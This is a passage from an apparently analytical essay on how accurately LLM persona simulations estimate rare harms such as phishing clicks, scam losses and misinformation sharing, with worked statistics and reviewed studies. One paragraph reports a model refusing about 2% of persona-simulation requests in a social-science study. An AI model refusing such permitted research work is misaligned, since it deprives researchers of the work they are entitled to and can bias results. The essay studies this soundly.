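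The low average for behaviour is also hard to interpret. Agents that ignored the difference between the two conditions would score 50, and agents that perfectly reproduced a modest human effect would score only slightly higher. An average of 56.1 could therefore mean that the agents react too weakly, react about as people do, or exaggerate some effects and reverse others. Scoring 90 requires a ratio of about 40, which few experiments on people are likely to produce.

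Reversing the formula shows that some of the simulated effects were extreme. In one test, participants answer sensitive questions on a web page that looks either casual or professional, and the original study found more disclosure on the casual page. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 76.1 with demographic personas, which corresponds to about 11 times as much disclosure on the casual page. With scenario-primed personas, it scored 1.05, which corresponds to nearly 50 times as much on the professional page.

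Li and colleagues may also have scored one test backwards. In the original experiment, people disclosed more when they had explicit control over which answers the researchers would publish. Their appendix describes the ratio as disclosure under low control divided by disclosure under high control, which would give high scores to agents that did the opposite of the real participants. The mistake may be only in the description, but it matters because they cite reversals on this test as a reason for caution about simulated users.

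The attitude and coherence scores do use human data. For attitudes, the score is 100 × (1 − |d| ÷ 2), where d is the gap between the simulated and human averages, measured in standard deviations. An average score of 65.9 means a typical gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, usually considered medium to large. But because d compares only the averages, a population in which every agent gave the average human answer would score 100. This is a risk because agents can give nearly uniform answers. When asked whether they shred or burn personal documents, 754 of 759 scenario-primed agents chose the top of a five-point scale, compared with 461 of 759 security-primed agents.

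The wording of the prompt can also change levels. Li and colleagues told the agents to make quick, intuitive judgements that balance benefit, trust, effort and risk, as theories of everyday decision-making suggest people do. This raised the average score across four models by 2.6 points. In the shoplifting test, it reduced the number of agents that admitted the theft from 21 to 10 out of 100. Li and colleagues describe these decisions as similar, but the same drop in the number of agents paying a scammer would roughly halve the estimated harm rate.

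The benchmark can still help researchers find simulations that get the direction of an effect wrong. Li and colleagues have committed to releasing the agents' raw answers. Researchers could use these to calculate simulated rates and compare them with the human rates, where the original studies report rates for each condition.

### Belief in false claims

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) matched simulated people to specific survey participants, which is a stricter comparison than matching a population's demographics. They used three online surveys that asked people whether they believed and would share certain false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The surveys also recorded participants' demographics, attitudes, media habits and personal networks, including whom they talked to about health.

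Choi and colleagues turned each participant's answers into a profile, gave it to a language model, and asked the model how that person would respond to the same claims. They ran 13 configurations, which varied the model and how much it reasoned before answering. The table gives rank correlations for the answers averaged across all 13 configurations, using the original prompt.

| | US health, 2023 | US climate, 2025 | South Korean pandemic politics, 2020 |
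|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 486 | 377 | 708 |
| Simulated and human belief | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Simulated and human sharing | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Belief and sharing, real people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Belief and sharing, simulated people | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The simulations were somewhat better than chance at identifying who believed the claims, but close to chance at identifying who would share the Korean political claims. A simulation can still estimate a population's rate without identifying the right individuals if its errors cancel out, so these correlations don't show whether the simulated rates of belief and sharing were accurate.

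The climate survey is a better test of levels because participants either agreed or disagreed with each claim. On average, they agreed with 50% of the claims and said they were likely to share 23%. Choi and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between the simulated and human answers, which is how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance for belief ranged from 0.056 to 0.435 across the 13 configurations. At 0.056, the simulated and human averages for belief differ by at most about 6 percentage points. The worst configuration was only slightly better than a simulation in which nobody believed any of the claims, which would have a distance of 0.50.

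For sharing, the distance ranged from 0.039 to 0.222. A simulation in which nobody shared anything would score about 0.23, so the worst configuration was again little better than that. The two configurations that came closest on belief ranked ninth and tenth on sharing. Some configurations estimated a level to within a few percentage points, but a researcher would have needed the human answers to know which ones. An error of 4 points would also be far too large for many harms. If 2% of people lose money to a scam, the simulation could estimate 6%, three times the true rate.

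### Too much attitude, too little company

Real people often share things they don't believe, perhaps because a story is funny or signals which side they are on. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. Simulated people rarely separated belief from sharing (last two rows of the table). In a simulation like this, a fact-check that reduced belief would appear to reduce sharing almost as much, but the reduction in sharing among real people could be much smaller.

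The profiles also predicted the simulated answers too well. In a regression model fitted by Choi and colleagues, the profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real participants' answers, depending on the survey and question. With the original prompt, they explained 58% to 86% of the variation in simulated participants' answers. Simulated people with the same age, politics and trust in science mostly agree about a claim, while real people who match on these traits often disagree.

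Part of this gap probably comes from averaging the 13 configurations before the analysis, which removes much of the random variation between them. If half of the variation in each configuration's answers were independent noise, averaging 13 of them would raise the explained share from 50% to 93%. Averaging would also strengthen the correlation between belief and sharing. A single model's simulated answers are therefore probably less predictable than these results suggest, though Choi and colleagues don't report by how much.

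A simulation that exaggerates the link between attitudes and answers could mislead anyone who uses it to target an intervention. Suppose a health agency simulates a campaign for people with low trust in science. If the simulation ties low trust too closely to belief in misinformation, too many of the simulated believers will be in the target group, and the campaign will seem to reach more believers than it would in reality.

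The simulated answers barely depended on personal networks. When Choi and colleagues removed network information from the regression, the regression explained noticeably less of the variation among real people, but almost as much as before among simulated ones. This was true whether the prompt described the network first or last. Attitudes also appeared more often than networks in the models' written reasoning. The human results are less certain. For sharing political claims, all the features together explained only 4% of the variation among real people, so the contribution of any one group is hard to estimate.

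Choi and colleagues conclude that such simulations are better for diagnosing how models deviate from human judgement than for replacing human respondents. Their human data are also limited, because all three surveys used online panels and asked about willingness to share, not actual sharing. The models read text descriptions of the climate memes that real participants saw as images.

### Phishing victims with personalities

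Soon after GPT-4 came out, Asfour and Murillo (2023) used it to simulate phishing targets in *Harnessing large language models to simulate realistic human responses*. The model responded to phishing emails as people with different Big Five personality traits. They concluded that it could simulate human responses realistically and that certain traits made the simulated people more susceptible. But a realistic reply to a phishing email doesn't show how many people would send it. GPT-4 could also have learned which traits researchers associate with susceptibility and written its replies to fit.

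Assaf and Lynar (2024), in *Human Testing using Large-Language Models*, instead asked GPT-4 for probabilities. GPT-4 played 50 employees with different jobs, ages, technical skills and Myers-Briggs personality types. In one scenario, a stressed stranger who had forgotten an access pass asked to come into the building, and GPT-4 gave the probability that the employee would let them in. The researchers simulated each employee five times, once without security training and once with each of four kinds of training.

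This design measures how much GPT-4 predicts training will help. That prediction could easily be wrong, since training made no detectable difference to real employees' clicks in Rozema and Davis's field experiment. Assaf and Lynar did a preliminary check of their method against a general survey of 1,010 people aged 15 to 30. Agreement with such a survey would be some evidence that the model can predict people's answers, but wouldn't show that it correctly estimates how likely people are to let in a stranger.

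In Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki's *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), a simulated victim rates how likely it is to click a link on a scale from 1 to 10. Nobody has calibrated this scale against how often real people click, so a rating of 7 can't be read as a 70% click rate. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of their messages on real people is uncertain and that conclusive evidence would require real-world validation.

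### Modelling memory instead of personality

Some psychologists and engineers simulate phishing decisions without a persona. Their models use instance-based learning, a theory in which people judge a new situation by remembering similar ones. Past emails count for more if they are recent, frequent or similar to the new message. In a simplified version, the model's suspicion of a new email is

suspicion = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

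where wᵢ is how strongly a remembered email i comes to mind, and sᵢ is 1 if it was phishing and 0 if it was genuine. Suppose someone remembers nine genuine delivery notices, each with a weight of 1, and one recent fake with a weight of 3. Their suspicion of the next delivery notice is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. Months later the fake has faded to a weight of 0.5, and suspicion falls to about 5%. The person has become easier to fool, although a persona written for them would be the same on both days.

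Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues (2019) used an early model of this kind to show that users who usually behave safely can fall for phishing in certain circumstances. Cranford, Singh and colleagues (2021) later built a model in ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human memory and thought. It predicted how people behaved in a phishing-training experiment and then in a second phishing study. The second result is more valuable because a model can fit a single experiment for reasons that don't carry over to others.

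These models can also represent differences between people, because each simulated person can have a different history of emails. A slide presentation of this work, *Toward Personalized Adaptive Anti Phishing Training and Automated Assistants*, compares 300 simulated participants with 97 real people who rated how suspicious emails were, and reports that the model accurately predicted individual differences. The simulated participants varied more than the real ones, which the slides attribute to the larger number of simulated participants. A larger group tends to contain more extreme members, but its standard deviation should stay about the same, so the model may also produce too much variation. Language models with personas usually produce too little.

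This approach is weakest at capturing what an email means. To find similar memories, the model needs a numerical description of each message, and a simple description misses much of what a person would notice. Early experiments in the dissertation *Evaluating text representations in cognitive models of human decision making* found that existing models poorly captured how people recall and interpret complex emails. In *Modeling Phishing Decision using Instance Based Learning and Natural Language Processing*, Xu, Singh and Rajivan tested several standard ways of turning text into numbers against human responses from a laboratory experiment. They found that descriptions reflecting the meanings people give to an email in context had an advantage. *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions* later reported substantially better predictions from richer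 descriptions built with neural networks.

Combining the two approaches therefore seems promising. A language model could interpret the message, and a memory model tested on human decisions could determine the response. But people in a laboratory know that their task is to judge emails, so a model that predicts their judgements would still need data on how often employees open a message and how closely they read it before it could predict a workplace click rate.

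### The same emails for real and simulated employees

The most informative test would be to send identical phishing emails to a real workforce and a simulated version of it. A brief search of research papers and the web found no study that did this. Miao and colleagues came close. They compared simulated email traffic with real traffic, but sent phishing emails only to simulated recipients.

Employers already collect the human data for this test when they send imitation phishing emails to their staff. Before the next mailing, researchers could give the same emails to agents that match the workforce and publish the predicted click rates before anyone sees the real ones. If 2,000 employees received an email and 4% clicked, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, small enough to rule out a prediction of 8%. Using several emails of varying difficulty would also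 test whether the simulation ranks them correctly, and sending repeated emails to the same employees would test whether simulated clicks are concentrated among as few people as real clicks are.

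## Why personas misstate rare behaviour

Researchers have compared persona-based answers with human ones across many surveys and experiments, mostly outside security, and they keep finding the same errors. For example, simulated people differ too little from one another and know too much. An error that hardly matters for a common behaviour can change the estimated rate of a rare one many times over, and many of the simulated harms are rare.

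### Small errors and rare harms

Suppose susceptibility to a scam follows a normal distribution, and everyone above a certain threshold loses money. The threshold is t standard deviations above the real average. If a simulation shifts the average by m of those standard deviations and multiplies the spread by s, the simulated harm rate is

rate = 1 − Φ((t − m) ÷ s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table shows the results for thresholds of 0.5, 2 and 3 standard deviations.

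| Error in the simulation | Common harm | Rare harm | Very rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Spread a quarter too small | 25% | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| Spread half the real size | 16% | 0.003% | almost zero |
| Average half a standard deviation too high | 50% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Average half a standard deviation too high and spread a quarter too small | 50% | 2.3% | 0.04% |

Halving the spread roughly halves the rate of the common harm but divides the rate of the rare harm by about 700. An error in the average can raise the simulated rate, so the rate isn't necessarily too low just because the agents are too alike.

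In the last row, the two errors cancel exactly for the rare harm, but the simulation would still misestimate the effect of an intervention. If a campaign lowered everyone's susceptibility by a quarter of a standard deviation, the real rate would fall by 46% and the simulated rate by 57%.

Real susceptibility may not be normally distributed, so these figures only illustrate the problem. Rare answers were also hard to simulate in a direct test. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from Dutch survey panel members' earlier answers and compared the personas' responses with the same people's later answers. The personas did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on subjective, varied or rare responses.

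### Too little variety

Simulated people tend to differ too little from one another, a problem called variance compression. Wu and colleagues trace it to training, which rewards a language model for predicting the most likely next words. This favours common views over unusual ones, so the model tends to answer as an "average persona" whatever description it receives.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured the compression in four public datasets. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was typically 0.63, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.99 times that of the human answers. If susceptibility to a scam were compressed as much as these survey answers, a real harm rate of 2.3% would appear as 0.08%, 0.03%, 0.002% and 2.2% respectively.

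The dataset with almost no compression used GPT-3, the oldest model of the four, so newer models don't necessarily vary more. The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 0.70 times the human spread when it received only demographic details, while the older GPT-4o showed little compression.

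### Cautious, agreeable and well informed

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to be a helpful and safe assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicted the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments less well after this further training than before it. In the Qwen family, the average gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These averages are small, but reasoning tasks had some of the largest gaps, possibly because people rely on mental shortcuts that the further training removes.

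A less human-like model could make the estimated harm rate too high or too low. Li and colleagues found that agents often applied security rules too strictly or behaved ideally, which would lower the estimate. Agreeableness could raise it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulations couldn't represent people who gradually lose interest. The problem was specific to those people; the simulated customers weren't too polite in general. Simulated scam victims who never lose interest would be too easy to defraud, which would raise the estimate.

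Both tendencies can occur in the same agents. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested digital twins, LLM agents that each imitate one real person. The twins were more likely than the people they imitated to say that people are fair and can be trusted, which would presumably make them easier to deceive. But they also tended to answer perfectly when questions had a correct answer, including in a study about fees and surcharges. A persona can describe someone who knows little about scams, but the model playing that person has still learned from a great deal of writing about them.

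Some models also refuse to play a persona. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) planned to simulate 4,277 participants in social science experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 98 requests, or about 2% of participants if each request was for one participant. Losing 2% of participants hardly changes an average, but it could remove most of the victims of a rare harm if the model refused mainly when someone was about to be harmed.

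An agent also reads every email carefully, which can make the simulated click rate too high or too low. About half of the recipients in Bethany and colleagues' experiment never opened the email, so an agent that reads every email may click more often than people do. But people who read in a hurry may miss an odd address that an agent would notice, which would make the simulated rate too low.

In an invented example, half of employees open an email, and 80% of those who open it are in a hurry. If 30% of hurried readers and 5% of careful readers click, the real click rate among all employees is 12.5%. A simulation in which every agent reads the email carefully would give 5%, which is too low. If hurried readers were no more likely to click than careful ones, the real rate would be 2.5%, and the same simulation would be too high. Writing "you are busy" in the persona doesn't solve this, because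 the model still processes the whole email and then predicts what a busy person would do.

### Stereotypes and unused details

Wu and colleagues argue that the same training that produces an average persona also erases differences within social groups, leaving a stereotype of each. Bang, Kim and Min measured this stereotyping in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), using three model families and three US surveys. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones, and simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as human opinions.

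These correlations matter when harm requires a combination of traits. Suppose a romance scam succeeds only with people in the top tenth for both loneliness and trust. In Park and colleagues' data, the average strength of correlation between two survey answers was 0.12 for real people and 0.36 for demographic personas. If loneliness and trust were normally distributed and correlated at 0.12, about 1.4% of people would be in the top tenth for both. At 0.36, the share would be 2.5%. Stereotyping could therefore raise the estimated harm rate even if the average and spread of each trait were exactly right. If the two traits were negatively correlated, exaggerating that link would lower the estimate.

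Models rely too heavily on a few details, such as political party, and make little use of most others. When Binz and colleagues gave models facts such as a participant's age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, the accuracy with which the models predicted that person's choices changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) likewise found that personas did not clearly improve accuracy overall, across more than 70,000 answers to a US survey. Personas distorted answers more for some underrepresented groups, which is a problem if a harm is concentrated in those groups.

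One likely reason is that most details in a persona have little to do with the question being asked. Ahn and colleagues separated lasting differences in how people answer particular questions from random changes of mind. On ten questions about support for policies, the simulations captured about a quarter of these lasting differences. On 29 other questions they captured less than 1%, although real people differed almost as much. Knowing that a bus driver is 58 and lives alone may help equally little in predicting whether he will pay a fake parcel fee.

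### Remembered experiments

Models' training data probably includes descriptions of many of the studies that researchers use to test them. In Solomon Asch's classic experiment on conformity, people said which of several lines matched another in length after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. About a third of participants' answers followed the group. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models, using both lines and invented strings of symbols.

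When Llama 3.3 70B had an agreeable persona and a prompt that named the experiment, it followed the group in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with symbols. Its conformity therefore seems to depend on recognising the textbook task. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins showed a strong default effect (the tendency to keep a preselected option) in a classic version of the test but none in a new one.

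Recall doesn't explain every success. In Bose's experiment, another model, gpt-oss-120B, followed the group almost as often with symbols (85.8%) as with lines (96.7%). *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) also found that a model could reproduce participants' behaviour without recognising the study, or recognise the study and still fail to reproduce their behaviour. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that GPT-4 could also predict the effects of the unpublished studies in Hewitt and colleagues' test.

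A simulation may reproduce the victim rate of a famous scam because its model was trained on reports of that scam, and it could be much less accurate for a new one.

### Personas built from interviews

Rich descriptions of real people should reduce stereotyping and restore some of the missing variety. Park and colleagues gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, along with their survey answers. They then tested how well the models reproduced individual answers, the averages and spread of answers across the sample, and experimental effects.

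Personas built from demographic details predicted individual answers to a general survey with 60.4% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for personas built from interviews and surveys combined. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own answers 79.5% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so the demographic personas barely beat that baseline, while the richer ones clearly drew on information about each person.

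The richer personas also reduced the typical error in the average from 0.31 to 0.16 human standard deviations and raised the simulated spread from 70% to 87% of the human spread. If these errors applied to susceptibility, a real harm rate of 2.3% would appear as 0.05% to 0.8% with demographic personas and 0.7% to 1.7% with the richer ones, depending on the direction of the error in the average. The second range is much closer to the real rate but still too low, and the error in the average was larger than 0.16 for some questions.

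Park and colleagues simulated five experiments. Demographic personas exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2 and richer personas by 4.9, although the simulations ranked the five effects well. In one experiment, real people showed almost no effect, but demographic personas showed a statistically significant one. A simulation with this fault could make useless scam training look effective.

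The richer personas didn't help with five economic games in which participants could win or lose real money. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic personas and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players also leaned too far towards choices that maximised their earnings, and the interviews didn't correct this. These games are probably the closest of the study's outcomes to deciding whether to send a stranger money, so this failure matters more for fraud than the gains on survey questions do.

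### Digital twins in new studies

Peng and colleagues built their digital twins from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the twins and the people 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They mainly tested individual answers and averages, and some experimental effects. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and their human counterparts' averaged only 0.20. The twins varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

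The personas' average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten randomly chosen people. That might be enough for a rough idea of a common attitude, but if a harm affects 2% of people, a random group of ten would include no victims about four times in five.

Ahn and colleagues reanalysed most of these data and found that predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins. This shows how little the twins add about individuals, although the average can't replace simulation because calculating it requires human answers. Estimating a population rate requires the right spread of answers, even if the individual predictions are inaccurate, but many studies don't check the spread. Of the 52 empirical papers on simulated respondents that Ahn and colleagues reviewed,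 35 tested only the averages.

Ahn and colleagues also examined a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on people's earlier answers. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the typical error in its averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is roughly 0.8 standard deviations.

If the original model's errors were the same for susceptibility, its estimate of a real rate of 2.3% would fall between 0.01% and 0.4%. The fine-tuned model's estimate could fall anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Fixing the spread without fixing the average would therefore replace a predictable underestimate with an error that could go in either direction.

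### Models trained on human behaviour

Other researchers have trained models on much larger collections of human choices. The best known is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Researchers have mainly tested it on individual choices. Binz and colleagues found that it predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than the original Llama model on tasks outside its training data. But when Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1, possibly because its underlying Llama model was weaker or because the question format was unfamiliar.

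In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data. All of them beat the best untrained model on people held out from the original experiments, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. They conclude that such models can be trusted for the kinds of experiment in their training data but have not been validated on other kinds. A scam that unfolds over several weeks is very different from most laboratory tasks.

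*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) describes Socrates, a model trained on social science experiments that matched the distribution of human answers 13% more closely than GPT-4o. Ahn and colleagues later tested it on individual answers in 40 studies outside its training data, where it explained 1.8% of the differences between people, about the same as an ordinary GPT-4o-mini. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same trade-off more generally. General-purpose models underestimated human diversity, while behaviour-trained models were often worse at predicting individuals' answers.

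Ye and colleagues' model, Chiron, has the most encouraging results. Part of its training uses artificial participants whose answers match the averages, spreads and effects that researchers published for real experiments. The model sees the same question many times with different answers, so it learns to produce a range. Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on all three kinds of outcome and compared it with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

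- For individual answers, its accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for the other three.
- For levels, its error in the distribution of answers was 0.076, while the others' errors were at least 0.125.
- For effects, its typical error was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 to 3.90.

The last result is a large improvement, but an error of 0.22 is still about the size of what psychologists call a small effect. Chiron correctly identified 14 cases in which a treatment did nothing, compared with 2 to 5 for the other models, but it detected only 20 real effects, while the others detected 29 to 31.

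The tests of levels and effects used 15 studies from management and psychology journals. Matching the average and spread of the answers in those studies doesn't ensure a correct rate for rare behaviour. Distributions with the same average and standard deviation can have anywhere from 0% to 20% of people at least two standard deviations above the average. Chiron may well reproduce more of the distribution's shape than its average and spread, but only a test on rare outcomes could show this. Ye and colleagues say that validation with real people remains essential.

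### Prompts for haste and variety

A better prompt would be a much easier way, if it worked, to make agents act like people with limited time, knowledge and attention, which economists call bounded rationality. Li and colleagues tried this by telling agents to make quick, intuitive judgements. They tested the instruction on attitudes, the direction of effects and the links between traits, but these tests didn't show whether the resulting drop in admitted shoplifting was realistic.

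Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model shows a behaviour. In Bose's experiment with the named conformity task, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 0.4% of trials with no persona and in 46.2% with a one-sentence agreeable persona.

Researchers also try to restore variety by making a model's word choices more random, asking for diverse answers or adding invented life stories. Bang and colleagues tested how these methods affect the structure and stability of survey answers. The methods weakened the exaggerated correlations, but mainly by adding noise. When the researchers repeated the survey with a simulated gap of ten days, agents based on a Qwen model were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people.

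Noise in agents' responses can greatly inflate a yearly harm rate, because it spreads repeated losses over more people. If a stable trait makes the same 2.3% of people fall for all 12 scam messages in a year, the yearly rate is also 2.3%. If each agent instead has an independent 2.3% chance of falling for each message, 24% of them fall for at least one.

Bang and colleagues' method gives each agent stable underlying leanings instead of random variation. It was far more consistent than any alternative that matched its accuracy on correlations. But its errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people, and it only partly improved how the agents responded to a question's framing.

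## What happens to errors when simulated people interact

Many harms depend on how people respond to one another. For example, a hijacked account sends a scam to the owner's friends, a neighbour passes on a warning, or a rumour sounds more credible each time someone repeats it. So a simulated population could still have the wrong harm rate even if researchers removed every bias from the individual personas.

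### Accurate individuals, wrong group

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses two small invented examples to prove this. In one, people and agents have the same beliefs but act on them differently. A change in the rules of a game raises the share of both groups who think cooperation pays from 25% to 75%. People cooperate only if they think it pays, so their cooperation rate rises by the same amount. The agents cooperate whatever they believe, so their rate is 100% before and after. A survey of beliefs would find no difference between the two groups, even though the rule change affects only people's behaviour. Similarly, agents could find a phishing email exactly as suspicious as people do and still click on it more or less often.

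In the other example, even the individual actions of people and agents match. Two players each choose 0 or 1 in two rounds, and they succeed if their second choices are the same. Both choose at random in the first round, and player A then repeats that choice. If player B can't see what A chose, B also repeats its own first choice, and the pair succeeds half the time. If B can see A's choice, a human B copies it and the pair always succeeds, but an agent B does the opposite and the pair always fails. Showing B the choice raises the success rate by 50 percentage points among people and lowers it by 50 points among agents. Yet every player chooses 1 exactly half the time in each round, so comparing how often individual players make each choice would reveal no difference.

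A simulation could match how often each employee approves fraudulent payments and still be far from the company's real losses, because those also depend on how one employee's decision affects another's. Suppose a company requires two employees to approve each payment, and each of them approves 10% of fraudulent requests. If they decide independently, 1% of the requests get through. If the second employee always copies the first, 10% do. If the second becomes suspicious whenever the first approves, none may get through, even though the second still approves 10% overall.

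### Predicting an effect and reproducing it

Zheng and colleagues built REFLEX, a set of 30 simulated experiments based on classic human studies, to test how well models reproduce group effects. Each experiment changes one factor, such as whether players can punish those who contribute little to a shared fund. For every experiment, eight models first read a description and predicted the direction of the effect. Each model then played all the participants, often 8 or 12 of them over several rounds, and the researchers calculated the effect from what the participants did.

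The net directional score is the share of results in the same direction as the human study minus the share in the opposite direction. A score of 1 means that every result was in the right direction, and 0 means that right and wrong directions were equally common. GLM-5.3 had the best scores on both tasks:

| GLM-5.3, average over 30 experiments | Same direction | No effect | Opposite direction | Score |
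|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect | 27.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.847 |
| Simulating the effect | 19.8 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 0.453 |

The other seven models scored between 0.140 and 0.307 on simulation, and all eight predicted effects better than they reproduced them. When the researchers gave GLM-5.3 its own predictions before the simulation, its score rose only to 0.520, a difference that chance could explain.

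The gap between 0.847 and 0.453 probably overstates how much damage interaction does. The models may have read about these classic studies, which would help them predict the results. Also, any difference between the two conditions counted as an effect, however small, so some of the reversals may be noise. But even 0.453 is a generous measure for estimating harm, because it ignores effect size.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the simulated environments made the human results impossible to reproduce. They asked GLM-5.3 to write fixed rules for the participants instead of playing the participants itself. The rules scored 0.853, so the environments do allow the right results. This doesn't show that the rules describe people well, because GLM-5.3 knew how each environment worked and could have written rules that led to the result it expected.

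The researchers suggest that errors build up at each step between the cause and the outcome. They graded the experiments from 1 to 4 by the number of steps, and longer chains went with poorer results, though there were clear exceptions. An experiment on problem-solving in groups with intermittent contact had the highest grade but came out right in every run, while one on ratings had the lowest grade and scored 0. The pattern is only modest support for their explanation, because they assigned the grades by hand and experiments with longer chains may be harder for other reasons.

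The seven experiments on networks and communication had the worst average score, 0.011, which means that right and wrong directions were almost equally common. This is a bad sign for simulations of rumours or scams that spread between people. One of these experiments tests whether people are more likely to adopt something new in a clustered network, where a person's contacts tend to know one another, than in a random one. In the human study, clustering increased adoption. In one simulated run, 2 of the 16 agents started as adopters, and the other 14 responded as follows:

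| | Random network | Clustered network |
|---|---|---|
| Heard about it from a contact | 14 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Adopted, among those who heard | 50% | 50% |
| Adopted, among all 14 | 50% | 29% |

The two networks differed in exposure but not in susceptibility. Only four agents connected the cluster to everyone else, and none adopted, so the news never reached the rest. In the earlier parcel text example, the researcher set the exposure and the model determined only the susceptibility. When agents pass messages on, the model determines both, so one error can affect the harm rate twice.

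### When a small error becomes a large one

The standard equation for the final size of an epidemic shows how much this can matter:

z = 1 − exp(−R × z)

Here z is the share of the population eventually affected, and R is the average number of people to whom each affected person passes the problem while almost everyone is still unaffected. In a population of N people, z × N are eventually affected, and each has a chance of R ÷ N of affecting any particular person. The chance of escaping all of them is (1 − R ÷ N) raised to the power z × N, which is close to exp(−R × z) when N is large. The equation sets this chance equal to the share of people who escape, 1 − z.

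Suppose a scam hijacks each victim's account and sends itself to 100 other people. If 1.1% of recipients fall for it, R is 1.1.

| Recipients who fall for it | R | Population eventually affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.9 | Close to 0% |
| 1.1% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.3% | 1.3 | 42% |
| 2.0% | 2.0 | 80% |
| 2.4% | 2.4 | 88% |

If the true susceptibility is 1.1% and the simulated susceptibility is 1.3%, that error of 0.2 percentage points more than doubles the estimated harm rate. None of the comparisons with human data described so far found errors nearly that small. Errors matter less in the same equation when susceptibility is higher. Increasing it by a fifth, from 2.0% to 2.4%, increases the harm rate by only a tenth, because most people are affected either way. Interaction magnifies errors most when R is near 1, where a scam can only just spread.

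Chance also matters most near that point. If R is 1.1 and the scam starts with a single victim, it dies out early about 82% of the time and otherwise reaches roughly 18% of people. A researcher who ran this simulation once would most likely conclude that the scam was harmless.

The equation assumes that everyone is equally susceptible, that victims contact people at random, and that nobody spreads warnings. Real scams break all three assumptions, so these percentages show how sensitive the result can be but are not forecasts for any particular scam.

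### Right at the start, wrong at the end

Errors can also grow as agents respond to one another over time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with a game in which four players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund. The group gains if everyone contributes, but each player gains by holding back. People typically contribute about half their money in the first round and about 15% by the tenth, as they see others holding back.

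Eight of the eleven models with complete results were close to the human average in the first round, but none was close in the last. Seven contributed more by the end than at the start, three didn't change, and the only one whose contributions fell had started far too low. In a simple rule-based model, where players contribute if others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, which is much closer to the human pattern. The language models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones may do better. Even so, a simulation that matches how people react to one message may be wrong about a scam that takes three weeks of conversation.

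Conversely, a simulation can produce a realistic total from unrealistic individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment on cooperation in networks. Llama 4 reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the stable period that followed, though this match is less impressive because the researchers picked Llama 4 from nine models for having the average closest to the human one. On a regular grid of 625 players, individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents than among people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points. The agents also responded differently to their neighbours' choices.

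Some apparent effects of interaction are already present before the agents interact. According to *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), agents with political personas gave polarised answers to a questionnaire before the simulation began. A researcher who looked only at the agents' final answers could attribute this division to the social network when it came from the personas. Questioning the agents beforehand is an easy way to avoid this mistake.

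### Changes that should make no difference

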